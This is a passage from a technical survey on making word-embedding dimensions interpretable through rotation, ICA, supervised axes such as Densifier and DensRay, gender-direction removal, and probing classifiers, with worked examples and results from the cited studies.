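In some rotated dimensions, words at one end often appear next to words at the other end in a sentence. One has *depends*, *rely* and *focused* at the positive end and *on*, *upon* and *onto* at the negative end. Another has *years*, *weeks* and *decades* opposite *many*, *several* and *ago*. Usually, though, one end is clearer than the other. Across the parsimax dimensions, the distance ratios of the two ends correlated at −0.73.

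In the table, orthogonal rotation seems to give more readable axes than oblique rotation or sparse coding, but that depends on whether Park and colleagues measured distances between the original vectors throughout or between the transformed vectors in each case. The choice affects only the results for oblique rotation and sparse coding, because orthogonal rotation preserves distances. Neither the paper nor the conference poster specifies which vectors they used. Their word similarity scores changed for the oblique and sparse vectors, so they must have used the transformed vectors for that task, at least. If they did the same for the distance ratio, only the comparison of the raw vectors with their orthogonal rotations is reliable.

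Madsen and colleagues make the more basic objection that the formula used in place of human judges relies on distances, which are closely related to how the top words were chosen. They think this largely invalidates the test.

A rotation that produces more extreme values tends to raise the distance ratio, whether or not a person would see the connection between the words. Suppose two word vectors of length 1 both have the value 0.8 on an axis and are otherwise unrelated. That axis alone gives them a cosine of 0.64, compared with 0.16 if the value is 0.4. Park and colleagues found a correlation of 0.845 between the distance ratio of a parsimax dimension and the size of its top values.

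The ratio is still informative because an orthogonal rotation can't move any words closer together. A dimension can score well only if the embedding already contains a tight group of words and the new axis points towards it. So the experiment shows that factor rotation finds such groups, and the sample word lists suggest that people can name many of them.

### Axes from singular value decomposition

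Zobnin chose axes with a much older technique, singular value decomposition. It factors the matrix of word vectors as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$, where $V$ is an orthogonal matrix, the columns of $U$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and $\Sigma$ has the singular values on its diagonal in descending order. Rotating by $V$ gives the new vectors $WV = U\Sigma$. The first axis is the direction along which the words' squared coordinates have the largest sum. Each later axis has the largest sum among directions at right angles to all the earlier ones. Principal component analysis (PCA) does the same after subtracting the average vector.

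If all the singular values differ, these axes are unique except for their signs. If two are equal, any rotation of the corresponding axes within their plane is just as good.

This matters for Zobnin, who asked whether one can find axes that survive retraining. He trained two 100-dimensional fastText models on the Russian Wikipedia, rotated each by its own $V$, and collected the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring words on every axis. On the leading axes, the two models shared many of these words, far more than before the rotation, and matching axes had nearly the same rank. Further down, the singular values were too close together to determine the axes reliably.

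Zobnin also looked at the leading axes of several published Russian models. Some axes grouped surnames, fairy-tale characters or foreign words sorted by language. Others grouped prepositions and conjunctions, words from Wikipedia's discussion pages, or tokens affected by capital letters and non-breaking spaces. So the strongest directions reflect the training text and its preparation as much as the meanings of words. Zobnin tried to describe the axes automatically with grammatical and semantic tags, but the descriptions weren't good enough to publish.

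The remaining axes are less useful. In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Tomáš Musil and David Mareček gave GPT-3.5 an intrusion question for each end of 512 dimensions, 1,024 in all. GPT-3.5 found the intruder in 292 cases for raw word2vec vectors and in only 274 for their principal components. They attribute this to PCA packing as much information as possible into the first few components and leaving mostly noise in the rest.

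### Zobnin's constant total

Zobnin supported his choice of axes with a measure of interpretability that has an interesting property. With every word vector scaled to length 1, the score of dimension $k$ is

$$\mathrm{interp}_k = \sum_{i,j} W_{ik}\,W_{jk}\,(W_i \cdot W_j).$$

The score is high when words with similar vectors also have similar values on dimension $k$. To get the total for the whole embedding, add up the scores of all dimensions. The dot product $W_i \cdot W_j$ is the same for every $k$, and the sum of $W_{ik}W_{jk}$ over $k$ is that same dot product again. Hence

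$$\sum_k \mathrm{interp}_k = \sum_{i,j} (W_i \cdot W_j)^2.$$

No axis appears on the right-hand side. An orthogonal transformation preserves all dot products, so it preserves the total as well. Zobnin proves this with matrix traces. By this measure, a rotation can make some dimensions more interpretable only by making others less so, and singular value decomposition takes this to the extreme. Its first axis gets the highest possible score, its second the highest possible score at right angles to the first, and so on. (For an axis in direction $q$, the score is $q^\top (W^\top W)^2 q$. Zobnin prints $(q^\top W^\top W q)^2$, which is correct only for the singular value axes themselves, but his conclusion holds.)

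This is compatible with the result of Park and colleagues, whose ratio rose for the average over all dimensions, though the two seem to conflict. A small example shows how both can hold. Two words have the vectors $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$ and $(1,-1)/\sqrt{2}$, and we rotate both by 45°.

| | First word | Second word | Zobnin's score, axis 1 | Zobnin's score, axis 2 | Sum of fourth powers | Row term of the rotation criterion |
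|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | (0.71, 0.71) | (0.71, −0.71) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| After | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

Before the rotation, both words have values of the same size on both axes. Afterwards, each word has a nonzero value only on its own axis. This makes the axes easier to name, yet Zobnin's score is 1 for each axis both before and after the rotation.

The reason is that his measure is quadratic in the rotated coordinates, while the rotation criteria use fourth powers. Rotating the axes never changes the sum of a vector's squared coordinates, which is its squared length, but it can change the sum of their fourth powers. For a vector of length 1 in two dimensions, the fourth powers add up to 0.5 if the coordinates are equal in size and to 1 if one of them is zero. Simple structure depends on how unevenly the squares are spread, which Zobnin's total doesn't measure.

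His theorem is therefore correct, but it concerns only one measure, and he wrote that it would be worth comparing that measure with human judgments. Şenel and colleagues kept this condition when they described the result in 2018, writing that it holds "based on this definition for interpretability". They dropped it in their 2022 paper on BiImp. There they equate better clustering with interpretability, report that improving it on some dimensions comes at the expense of the others, and call the gains from orthogonal transformations "relatively limited".

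The claim is too broad without the condition. Park and colleagues' distance ratio also covers all dimensions, and all four orthogonal rotations raised it for both skip-gram and GloVe. The theorem doesn't establish how far a rotation can raise such a score.

The example also shows a weakness of singular value decomposition. The two singular values in the example are equal, so the method cannot distinguish the clear axes from the muddled ones, or from any others. Fourth powers do differ between the clear and muddled axes. Independent component analysis uses this difference, after first transforming the whole embedding so that all its singular values are equal.

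### Independent component analysis

Independent component analysis (ICA) comes from signal processing, where engineers use it to separate individual voices in recordings of several people talking at once. Applied to an embedding, ICA models each coordinate as a mixture of hidden features and estimates those features in three steps.

1. Subtract the average vector, so that every coordinate has a mean of zero. Call the resulting matrix $X$.
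2. Whiten the vectors, by rotating them to their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation: $Z = XVD^{-1}$. Every coordinate now has a variance of 1 and no two are correlated.
3. Find the orthogonal matrix $R$ that makes the columns of $S = ZR$ as far from normally distributed as possible.

The last step relies on the central limit theorem. A sum of many independent quantities tends towards a normal distribution, or bell curve, so a mixture should look more like a bell curve than the quantities in it do. Whitening makes the variance the same in every direction, which removes the information that PCA uses. After that, only finer properties of the distribution, such as its skewness or the weight of its tails, can distinguish one axis from another.

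Excess kurtosis is a common measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. For a coordinate $s$ with mean 0 and variance 1, it is the average of $s^4$ minus 3. It is zero for a normal distribution and high when most words lie near zero and a few lie far out, as one would expect if the coordinate represents a specific concept. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, found a median of 30 across the axes of English fastText vectors after ICA.

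Fourth powers thus appear in ICA as well. On whitened vectors, every axis has the same total of squared values, so $\kappa$ has almost no effect, and quartimax, varimax, parsimax and factor parsimony all maximise the same sum of fourth powers, which amounts to maximising the total kurtosis. Yamagiwa and colleagues confirmed on 300-dimensional skip-gram vectors that all four gave the same distance ratio, 1.26. ICA scored 1.57, PCA scored 1.13, and whitened vectors kept as close as possible to their original axes scored 1.04.

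Their ICA software replaces $s^4$ with $\log\cosh s$, which grows much more slowly, so a few extreme words have less influence on where an axis points. This may be why ICA did better than varimax.

These four numbers are comparable with each other because the whitened versions are all rotations of one another and so have the same distances. They aren't comparable with those of Park and colleagues, who used cosine distances on unwhitened vectors, whereas Yamagiwa and colleagues used straight-line distances after whitening. Zobnin's measure would give all these axes the same score if applied directly to the whitened vectors, because it is the same for every rotation of an embedding whose singular values are all equal.

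ICA also helps people find intruders. Musil and Mareček gave three annotators the intrusion test on 512-dimensional word2vec vectors trained mainly on news. On average, the annotators found 31% of the intruders for the raw dimensions and 42% for the independent components, where guessing would give 20%. All three found the right intruder in 90 of the 1,024 questions for the raw dimensions and in 190 for the components. The difference was larger for GPT-3.5, which found 292 intruders for the raw dimensions and 467 for the components, and for GPT-4, which found 273 and 524.

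The 42% looks low because the test covered both ends of every component, and usually only one end has a meaning. If people always answered correctly for that end and guessed for the other, they would be right 60% of the time.

Musil and Mareček also grouped components by where their strongest words lie, meaning the words for which that component is larger than any other. In about seven out of ten components, most of these words were on one side. In the others, the words were spread over both sides, and the researchers suspect that these components are mostly noise. ICA always returns as many components as the user requests, so if the data contain fewer real ones, the rest are noise.

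Some readable components are narrower than general concepts. Some components from the news text stood for a single sport, for basketball scores, or for the surnames of famous people named David. Musil and Mareček see such components as information about the text, because they show how the embedding organises what it was trained on.

One can also combine components by multiplying them. In an embedding trained on fiction, one component had high values for words about sound and another for words about animals. The words with the highest product of the two included *growl*, *barking*, *purr* and *bleating*. Combining sound with doors gave *click*, *clang* and *creak*, and combining clothing with army gave *fatigues*, *uniforms* and *insignia*. These examples were picked by hand, so it isn't clear how often this works.

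In the vectors of Yamagiwa and colleagues, *ferrari* has large values on an axis for cars and one for Italian things, and *kurosawa* has large values on an axis for film and one for Japanese things. To test how much of a word's meaning its largest coordinates carry, they set all but the ten largest of each word's 300 coordinates to zero. They then tested the vectors on analogies about capital cities, counting an answer as correct if the right word was among the first ten results.

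| Coordinates kept | Original axes, whitened | PCA | Varimax | ICA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 3% | 17% | 57% |
| 10 | 26% | 37% | 44% | 90% |
| 100 | 94% | 95% | 94% | 97% |
| 300 | 97% | 97% | 97% | 97% |

This is better evidence than the distance ratio, because it doesn't depend on the top words of an axis being close together. The choice of axes makes no difference when all 300 coordinates are used, but it makes a large difference with only ten, and ICA puts most of what the task needs into the coordinates a reader would look at first. Other analogies were harder. For currencies, ICA got only 28% with ten coordinates, slightly less than varimax, and no method got more than 23% with all 300.

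### The same axes in different models

ICA starts its search from a random point, so its components could be as arbitrary as the raw axes. Musil and Mareček ran ICA twice on the same embedding and found that many components from one run correlated strongly with exactly one component from the other. This test is weaker than Zobnin's because they didn't retrain the embedding.

Yamagiwa and colleagues compared embeddings trained on different languages. They took published fastText vectors for English, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Chinese and Japanese, with 50,000 words each, and applied ICA to each language separately. They then used bilingual dictionaries to calculate how strongly each English axis correlated with each axis of another language, and paired the axes, starting with the strongest correlation.

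Many of the pairs matched well. All seven languages had axes for first names, ships and the sea, country names, plants, and meals. Choosing the best of 90,000 correlations would produce some decent matches by luck, but the researchers got much weaker matches when they put the principal components through the same procedure, so the matching procedure alone can't explain the result.

Axes also matched between fastText and BERT, whose vectors depend on context. On the axis for ships and the sea, two occurrences of *shore* that meant the edge of the sea had high values in BERT, while one from the phrase "shore up" was near zero. Image models had corresponding axes too. One axis had high values for pictures of bottles and beer, and the matching fastText axis had high values for *beer*, *bottle* and *wine*. The reference image model had learned from pictures with captions, which might explain the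 match with words, but two models without that connection to text also aligned well with fastText.

The title of their paper calls this geometry universal. They tested how universal it is by translating English words into five other languages, using the nearest vector as the translation.

| Method | Published vectors | After random rotation and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear map, fitted on translation pairs | 84.7% | 55.3% |
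| Best orthogonal map, fitted on translation pairs | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

ICA found the right translation for about one word in five, whereas a fitted rotation found it for more than four in five. On another set of vectors, which their makers had already aligned across languages, ICA reached 43% and the fitted rotation 78%. ICA was comparable only to the orthogonal map, and only after Yamagiwa and colleagues had scrambled the vectors, although they describe it as comparable to the fitted methods. The languages share many recognisable axes, but these don't correspond closely enough to replace a fitted map.

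The second column is more important for interpretation. Random rotation and rescaling ruined the orthogonal map but hardly affected ICA, because ICA whitens the embedding first. Multiplying an embedding by any invertible matrix and then whitening it changes the whitened original only by a rotation or reflection, so the search for non-Gaussian axes finds the same components, apart from their order and signs.

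Word2vec's training loss leaves this kind of matrix undetermined. Stretching the space changes the axes that factor rotation and singular value decomposition find, so their results depend on which of the equally good solutions training reached. In principle, ICA also removes this dependence.

### What whitening changes

The drawback is that ICA doesn't preserve the distances or angles between vectors in the original embedding. Its last step, an orthogonal rotation, preserves them, but the whitening before it doesn't. Suppose two words have the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), and the standard deviation over the vocabulary is 3 on the first axis and 1 on the second. Their cosine is 0.8. Whitening turns them into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine of 0.

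Whitening can be undone, so it loses no information. But the ICA coordinates don't add up to the cosines of the original vectors, so they don't directly explain the results of a search engine that ranks documents by those cosines. As a compromise, Yamagiwa and colleagues find the rotation on the whitened vectors, then apply it to the unscaled principal components. This preserves the original distances, but the new coordinates are no longer independent, and the order of the words on an axis can change.

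Whitening can also create structure that looks meaningful. The LessWrong post *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* re-examines a finding that related concepts in a language model lie at right angles after whitening. It finds the same for joy and sadness, which one would expect to point in opposite directions, and for concepts made up of randomly chosen words. Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly always close to perpendicular, so a right angle between two directions in a whitened space is no evidence that the model represents two concepts as separate.

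ICA makes its components uncorrelated and as independent as a rotation allows, but some dependence remains. *Understanding Higher-Order Correlations Among Semantic Components in Embeddings* (2024) measures this dependence by averaging $S_i^2 S_j^2$ over the vocabulary, where $S_i$ and $S_j$ are a word's values on two axes. The average would be 1 for independent axes, and it is higher if the same words tend to have extreme values on both. The row term of the Crawford–Ferguson criterion adds up the same products, so the remaining dependence is complexity that no rotation could remove. The study uses this measure to link related axes into a tree and sort them into ten clusters.

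ICA produces several hundred components in no particular order, so it helps readers to know which axes are related. *Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* (2024) describes two further results by Yamagiwa's group, one on ordering and grouping ICA components by meaning and the other on explaining cosine similarity. When the axes are readable, a few named components contribute most of the sum that makes up a cosine, so readers can tell in what respect two words are alike. This explanation applies to the cosine computed after whitening.

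*Transforming Hidden States into Binary Semantic Features* also suggests treating each component as a feature that a word either has or lacks. One could then find what two concepts have in common by taking the features that both have, which is easier to interpret than adding or multiplying vectors. Binary features fit the one-sided components that Musil and Mareček found, but they discard the differences of degree in the original coordinates.

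ICA can't return more components than the embedding has dimensions, and like the other rotations in this section, it doesn't let users choose which concepts get an axis. Someone who wants to know whether an embedding represents gender or sentiment may search all 300 axes and find that neither concept has its own, even though the embedding encodes both.

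## Rotating embeddings with labelled words

A list of words marked as positive or negative is enough to find a direction along which the two groups differ. An orthogonal transformation can then align the first axis with that direction without changing any distances or cosines. This gives an axis for sentiment without a search through hundreds of unlabelled axes.

### Densifier

Rothe, Ebert and Schütze (2016), in *Ultradense Word Embeddings by Orthogonal Transformation*, called their version of this Densifier. If $e_v$ is the vector of word $v$ and $q$ is a direction of length 1, then $q^\top(e_v - e_w)$ is the difference between the values of $v$ and $w$ on the new axis. With $l(v)$ for the label of $v$, Densifier looks for the direction that maximises

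$$\alpha \sum_{l(v) \ne l(w)} \big|q^\top(e_v - e_w)\big| \;-\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{l(v) = l(w)} \big|q^\top(e_v - e_w)\big|.$$

The first sum rewards distance between words of different classes, the second penalises distance between words of the same class, and the constant $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. A property can also have several dimensions, and the method then measures distances across all of them together.

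Densifier learns the whole rotation matrix by gradient descent. Each step leaves the matrix slightly non-orthogonal, so the method factors it as $USV^\top$ by singular value decomposition and replaces it with $UV^\top$, the nearest orthogonal matrix. This makes training sensitive to step size, because after too large a step the corrected matrix is practically a random new rotation. Rothe and colleagues start with large steps and shrink them by 1% each time. The matrix changes erratically at first, then improves sharply within about 50 steps.

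On vectors trained on Twitter, the most positive words included *#blessed* and *#happy*, although the labelled list had no hashtags. Rothe and colleagues also tested the axis on data from a 2015 public contest to rank words and phrases by sentiment. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Densifier scored 0.654, compared with 0.626 for the contest's winner. With only 77 labelled words, it still scored 0.627.

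One dimension ranked words by sentiment about as well as many did. Training a smaller embedding gave worse results, though. On a similar test, word2vec vectors trained with 60 dimensions scored 0.57, while those with 400 scored 0.66. Word frequency was much harder to find than sentiment, with a τ of 0.36 for English. Rothe and colleagues suggest that this is because embeddings are learned from context, and rare words can occur in the same contexts as common ones.

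### DensRay

Dufter and Schütze (2019), in *Analytical Methods for Interpretable Ultradense Word Embeddings*, found a way to avoid gradient descent. They replaced the absolute values in Densifier's formula with squares. Writing $d_{vw}$ for $e_v - e_w$, each squared difference is

$$(q^\top d_{vw})^2 = q^\top d_{vw} d_{vw}^\top q,$$

so $q$ moves outside the sums and the problem becomes

$$\max_{q^\top q = 1} q^\top A q, \qquad A = \alpha_{\ne}\sum_{l(v)\ne l(w)} d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top - \alpha_{=}\sum_{l(v) = l(w)} d_{vw}d_{vw}^\top.$$

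Because the matrix $A$ is symmetric, the solution is its eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue, which standard software can compute directly. (An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only stretches, and its eigenvalue is the amount of stretching.) Dufter and Schütze call this method DensRay. They suggest setting each weight to 1 divided by the number of pairs in its sum, which turns the sums into averages.

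Suppose two positive words have the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), and two negative words have (0.8, −0.6) and (0.6, −0.8). On the second axis, the squared differences between positive and negative words are 1.44, 1.96, 1.96 and 2.56, an average of 1.98. Within each class the squared difference is 0.04. On the first axis the averages are 0.02 between classes and 0.04 within them. The terms that mix the two axes cancel, so averaging over distinct pairs gives

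$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0.02 - 0.04 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.98 - 0.04 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.02 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.94 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The second axis has the largest eigenvalue, 1.94, so it encodes the property. The first axis has a negative eigenvalue, which means that words of the same class differ slightly more along it than words of different classes do.

The unlabelled methods would not have found this axis. Singular value decomposition can't identify it, because the squared coordinates have the same sum in every direction. Factor rotation would turn the axes by 45° and put positive and negative words on separate axes.

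When both classes contain $n$ words, the formula has a simple interpretation. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the two class averages, and let the covariance matrices $C_+$ and $C_-$ describe how the words of each class spread around their own average. Then

$$A = \delta\delta^\top - \frac{C_+ + C_-}{n-1}.$$

With hundreds of words, the last term is tiny and the top eigenvector points almost exactly along $\delta$, so DensRay's axis is the line from the average negative word to the average positive word. In the example, $\delta$ is (0, 1.4). If the classes differ in size, the spread of the words doesn't cancel completely and can tilt the axis.

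### A plain classifier did better

Dufter and Schütze compared both methods with a linear support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that fits the flat boundary with the widest margin between two classes. The direction perpendicular to that boundary can serve as an axis. All three methods learned from labelled words and then ranked other words.

| Kendall's τ | Densifier | DensRay | Linear SVM |
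|---|---|---|---|
| German sentiment | 0.636 | 0.631 | 0.677 |
| French sentiment | 0.469 | 0.471 | 0.565 |
| English sentiment, news vectors | 0.623 | 0.623 | 0.625 |
| English concreteness | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Mean of eight tests | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

DensRay performed as well as Densifier and was more stable. When Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random training lists of each size from words labelled for concreteness, Densifier's performance dropped sharply on at least one list of 512 words and one of 2,048. The drops disappeared when they left out the step that makes the matrix orthogonal again.

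The SVM probably did best because a difference between averages ignores how words spread within a class. Suppose positive words average one unit higher than negative words on each of two coordinates, but all words vary widely on the first coordinate and hardly at all on the second. The line between the averages gives both coordinates equal weight, so irrelevant variation in the first obscures the difference between the classes, whereas a classifier such as the SVM learns to rely on the second.

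This result shows that the rotation does not help find the property. Any direction can become the first axis of a rotated embedding, and Dufter and Schütze fill in the other axes with random directions at right angles to the SVM's. The methods differ only in how they pick one direction, and picking it with a linear classifier is the same as training a linear probe.

The direction that best predicts a label doesn't always best describe the property, though. In the example with two coordinates, the classifier nearly ignores the first one, even though positive words score higher on it. Dufter and Schütze also tested the methods on analogies, where the task was to learn a relation from pairs of words, such as singular and plural, and complete a new pair. They multiplied each candidate's value on the learned axis by its cosine with the given word. With Google's news vectors, DensRay's axis found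 48% of the answers in a varied collection of difficult analogies, slightly more than the SVM's (46%) and that of an earlier method based on logistic regression (45%). With fastText vectors, the figures were 60%, 60% and 61%. The type of relation mattered far more than the method. With the news vectors and DensRay, the results ranged from 88% for grammatical endings to 19% for dictionary relations such as antonyms.

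### Seed words and human ratings

Social scientists often build an axis from a few seed words. For danger, they might take *safe*, *harmless* and *calm* at one end and *dangerous*, *deadly* and *threatening* at the other, subtract the vectors in every opposite pair, and average the results. The axis is again the difference between two group averages, but with so few words it depends heavily on which ones the researcher chose.

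Erk and Apidianaki (2024), in *Adjusting Interpretable Dimensions in Embedding Space with Human Judgments*, tried to correct such axes with human ratings, for example of how dangerous various animals are. If $w_i$ is a word's vector and $y_i$ its rating, they look for a direction $f$ that makes

$$J = \alpha \sum_i (w_i \cdot f - c\,y_i - b)^2 + (1-\alpha)\big(1 - \cos(d, f)\big)$$

small, where $d$ is the seed axis and the constants $b$ and $c$ adjust the scale. The first part fits the ratings and the second keeps the direction close to the seed axis. Their best version also adds the seed words to the rated words, with extreme ratings.

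An axis fitted only to ratings reproduced them perfectly, even after Erk and Apidianaki had shuffled them among the words. Most of their categories had about 50 words, and 50 conditions are easy to satisfy with 300 free coordinates. On new words, the ratings-only axis put 54% of pairs in the right order, where guessing gives 50%. The seed axis got 64% and the combined method 80%. The combined method beat the seed axis for all 50 combinations of category and property. Its average lead was 27.3 percentage points in the fifth of combinations where the seed axis did worst, and 1.7 points in the fifth where the seed axis did best.

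The test probably overstates how well the combined method works, because it compares each new word mostly with words from the training data. An axis that reproduced the training ratings exactly and placed every new word near the middle of the scale would contain no information about the new words. It would still get about 72% of the pairs right, because a word in the middle is on the correct side of most extreme words. (The axis fitted to ratings alone gained little from this, since its predictions for new words were far off the scale.) The combined method beat that level with GloVe (80%) but not with BERT (71%) or RoBERTa, a similar model (69%). Guessing the average rating for every word would give a mean squared error of about 1. The combined method also did better than this with GloVe (0.7) but worse with BERT (2.0) and RoBERTa (1.9).

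### Removing a gender dimension

Once a property has its own axis, one can delete that axis. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed this in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (2016) to remove gender stereotypes from word vectors. They took the main direction among ten differences such as *she* minus *he*, and set the value along it to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition. They also placed the words of pairs such as *man* and *woman* at equal distances from the neutral words. This procedure is called hard debiasing.

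Dufter and Schütze tried it with DensRay, by deleting the first coordinate after the rotation. In the original vectors, the occupations that leaned most towards *woman* included *actress*, *housewife* and *registered nurse*, whose cosine similarities were about 0.2 higher with *woman* than with *man*. After the deletion, *lawyer*, *ambassador* and *attorney* headed the list, and the differences were about 0.1. They present this as an illustration and leave a quantitative test for later.

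Şenel and colleagues used BiImp, which places chosen concepts at the ends of an axis during training, to gather gender in one dimension. They deleted that dimension, then applied a stricter form of debiasing that covers the whole vocabulary. They then trained a classifier to recognise people's occupations from nearly 400,000 online biographies. With ordinary word2vec vectors, the classifier's success rate within an occupation differed between men and women by 9.4 percentage points on average. Hard debiasing increased the gap to 10.5 points, the stricter method alone reduced it to 8.7, and the stricter method combined with BiImp reduced it to 6.6. Overall accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.7%.

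Gonen and Goldberg (2019) had already shown in *Lipstick on a Pig* that much of the gender information remains after a gender direction is deleted. They took the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words in the original vectors, leaving out explicitly gendered words like *mother*, and sorted the debiased vectors into two clusters without using labels. After hard debiasing, the clusters still matched the original gender associations for 92.5% of the words, compared with 99.9% before. *Nurse* was no longer closer to *woman* than to *man*, but it was still close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. They wrote that the gender direction measures a word's gender association but "does not determine it".

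Their second test case, especially relevant to BiImp, was a version of GloVe trained to concentrate gender in its last coordinate so that users could drop it. A nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 of the vectors without that coordinate predicted the original gender association of 4,000 other words with 96.5% accuracy, hardly less than the 98.7% for ordinary GloVe. Şenel and colleagues cite this work but don't report this test, so the smaller gap they found between men and women doesn't show that the gender information is gone.

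The clustering algorithm divides the space with a flat boundary, so its result also shows that a linear classifier could have recovered most of the remaining information. One remedy is to repeat the removal. *Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes a 2020 method by Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues that trains a linear classifier for gender, removes the direction it uses, and then trains another on what is left. Ravfogel's group argued that gender information is spread over hundreds of directions. Klein and colleagues also describe an attempt to remove gender from BERT with DensRay. Editing a single attention head (one of the units that pass information between words) had little effect, and editing layers 7 to 10 had the most.

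*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) stops linear classifiers without repeated removal. It gives a formula for the smallest change that makes the vectors uncorrelated with a label. With two classes, this makes the class averages coincide, so no linear predictor can do better than a constant guess. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) covers two related methods. RLACE trains a linear predictor to recover the label and an editor to prevent it. SPLINCE removes the vectors' correlation with the label while preserving their correlation with a task that the user cares about.

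Nonlinear classifiers may still predict the labels after this edit. If every word's label is known, LEACE's smallest edit moves all the words in a class by the same amount. In the earlier example, it lowers the second coordinate of the positive words by 0.7 and raises that of the negative words by 0.7. The positive words move to (0.8, −0.1) and (0.6, 0.1), and the negative words to (0.8, 0.1) and (0.6, −0.1). Both classes now average (0.7, 0). But a word is positive exactly when one of its coordinates is above average and the other is below, so a nonlinear rule still separates the classes perfectly.

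He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove a further limit, which applies when the unwanted property is associated with the task. Suppose an edit hides gender within each profession, so that the men and women in a profession have the same average vector. Take two professions with averages $m_1$ and $m_0$, and let $\pi_1$ be the share of women and $\pi_0$ the share of men who are in the first. The overall averages for women and men then differ by

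$$(\pi_1 - \pi_0)(m_1 - m_0).$$

This is zero only if the professions have the same proportion of women or the same average vector, and in the second case a linear classifier couldn't tell the professions apart. So when the proportions differ, an edit can't hide gender both overall and within each profession while keeping the professions linearly distinguishable. He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays. After LEACE removed the presence of a chest tube from the embeddings, a classifier could still detect the tube among patients with the same diagnosis.

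### One rotation for several properties

The methods so far give each word a label, but *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (Limisiewicz and Mareček, 2020) uses rotation to look for whole structures, such as the grammatical tree that links each word in a sentence to the word it depends on. It builds on the structural probe, which trains a matrix $B$ to make the squared distance $\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2$ between two transformed word vectors equal the number of links between the words in the tree.

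Any such matrix factors as $B = UDV^\top$, where $U$ and $V$ are orthogonal and $D$ is diagonal. The final rotation $U$ doesn't change distances, so it drops out:

$$\lVert B(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2 = \lVert s \odot V^\top(h_i - h_j)\rVert^2.$$

Here $s$ lists the diagonal entries of $D$, and $\odot$ multiplies position by position. The probe rotates the space and then stretches or shrinks each new axis. An axis with a scale near zero is irrelevant to the structure. Several structures can share one rotation while each has its own scales, which shows whether they use the same axes.

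Limisiewicz and Mareček trained these probes on BERT's 1,024-dimensional vectors. For a word's depth in the grammatical tree, the correlation between predicted and true values was 0.858, about the same as for the ordinary structural probe. Without the rotation, the probe could only rescale BERT's original coordinates, and the correlation was 0.459 because the information about depth was not aligned with those coordinates.

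Many scales shrank to nearly zero during training. The probe for grammatical depth kept 137 axes, and with a sparsity penalty a single axis still gave a correlation of 0.822. Nineteen axes were enough for a noun's or verb's depth in WordNet's hierarchy, which runs from general to specific. When all the probes shared a rotation in layer 16, the probe for distances in the grammatical tree used 126 axes and the probe for distances in WordNet used 131, with none in common. Random choices would have overlapped on about 16. In BERT's last layer the separation almost disappeared. Limisiewicz and Mareček add that other annotations of grammar or word meaning might overlap.

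The constraint also made the probes less prone to memorisation. This was tested with randomly generated trees, which a probe can fit only by memorising them. The average correlation for real structures exceeded that for random ones by 0.673 with ordinary probes, 0.713 with rotations, and 0.726 when all the tasks shared one rotation.

### What stays unreadable

Each of these methods needs labels, ratings or annotated trees for every property, so they can confirm that an embedding encodes sentiment, but they won't reveal a property that nobody thought to label. Rothe and colleagues placed three properties in one rotated embedding and hoped to extend this to a dozen or so. With three labelled axes out of 300, the other 297 can rotate among themselves, which leaves 43,956 of the rotation's 44,850 parameters undetermined.

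The axes must also stay at right angles, so two related properties can't both have axes that match their true directions. Suppose the directions for two properties are 60° apart, at (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.87). If the first property's axis is (1, 0), the second's must be (0, 1), which is 30° away from its true direction. Matching the second property exactly would distort the first instead. Rothe and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that sentiment, concreteness and frequency were uncorrelated, but some sets of properties are correlated.

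A labelled axis can capture more than the property it is labelled for. The most positive words on Rothe and colleagues' news axis included *expertise*, *affordable*, *commitment* and *flexibility*, which sound as much like advertising as like good feeling. This can happen because the method separates the labelled words using whatever differences between them the embedding contains.

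## What a probing classifier shows

Besides defining a new axis, labelled words can be used to test what the existing vectors encode. A researcher freezes a model's weights so they no longer change, then passes labelled text through the model. This produces pairs of vectors and labels, such as each word's internal vector at one layer and its part of speech. The researcher then trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector alone, and checks it on sentences left out of the training.

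The simplest kind is a linear probe, which Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, write as

$$p(y \mid h) = \mathrm{softmax}(Ah + b).$$

The matrix $A$ has one row for each possible label. A label's score $s_k$ is the dot product of its row with the vector $h$, plus a constant from $b$. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities $e^{s_k}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$. Training adjusts $A$ and $b$ to make the correct labels more probable.

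Suppose a layer has two dimensions. In the training text, *run* has the vector (3, 1) as a noun and (1, 3) as a verb, and *walk* has (2, 0) as a noun and (0, 2) as a verb. A probe with the row (1, 0) for nouns, the row (0, 1) for verbs and no constants labels all four correctly. A held-out *swim* with the vector (2, 1) scores 2 as a noun and 1 as a verb, which gives a 73% probability that it is a noun.

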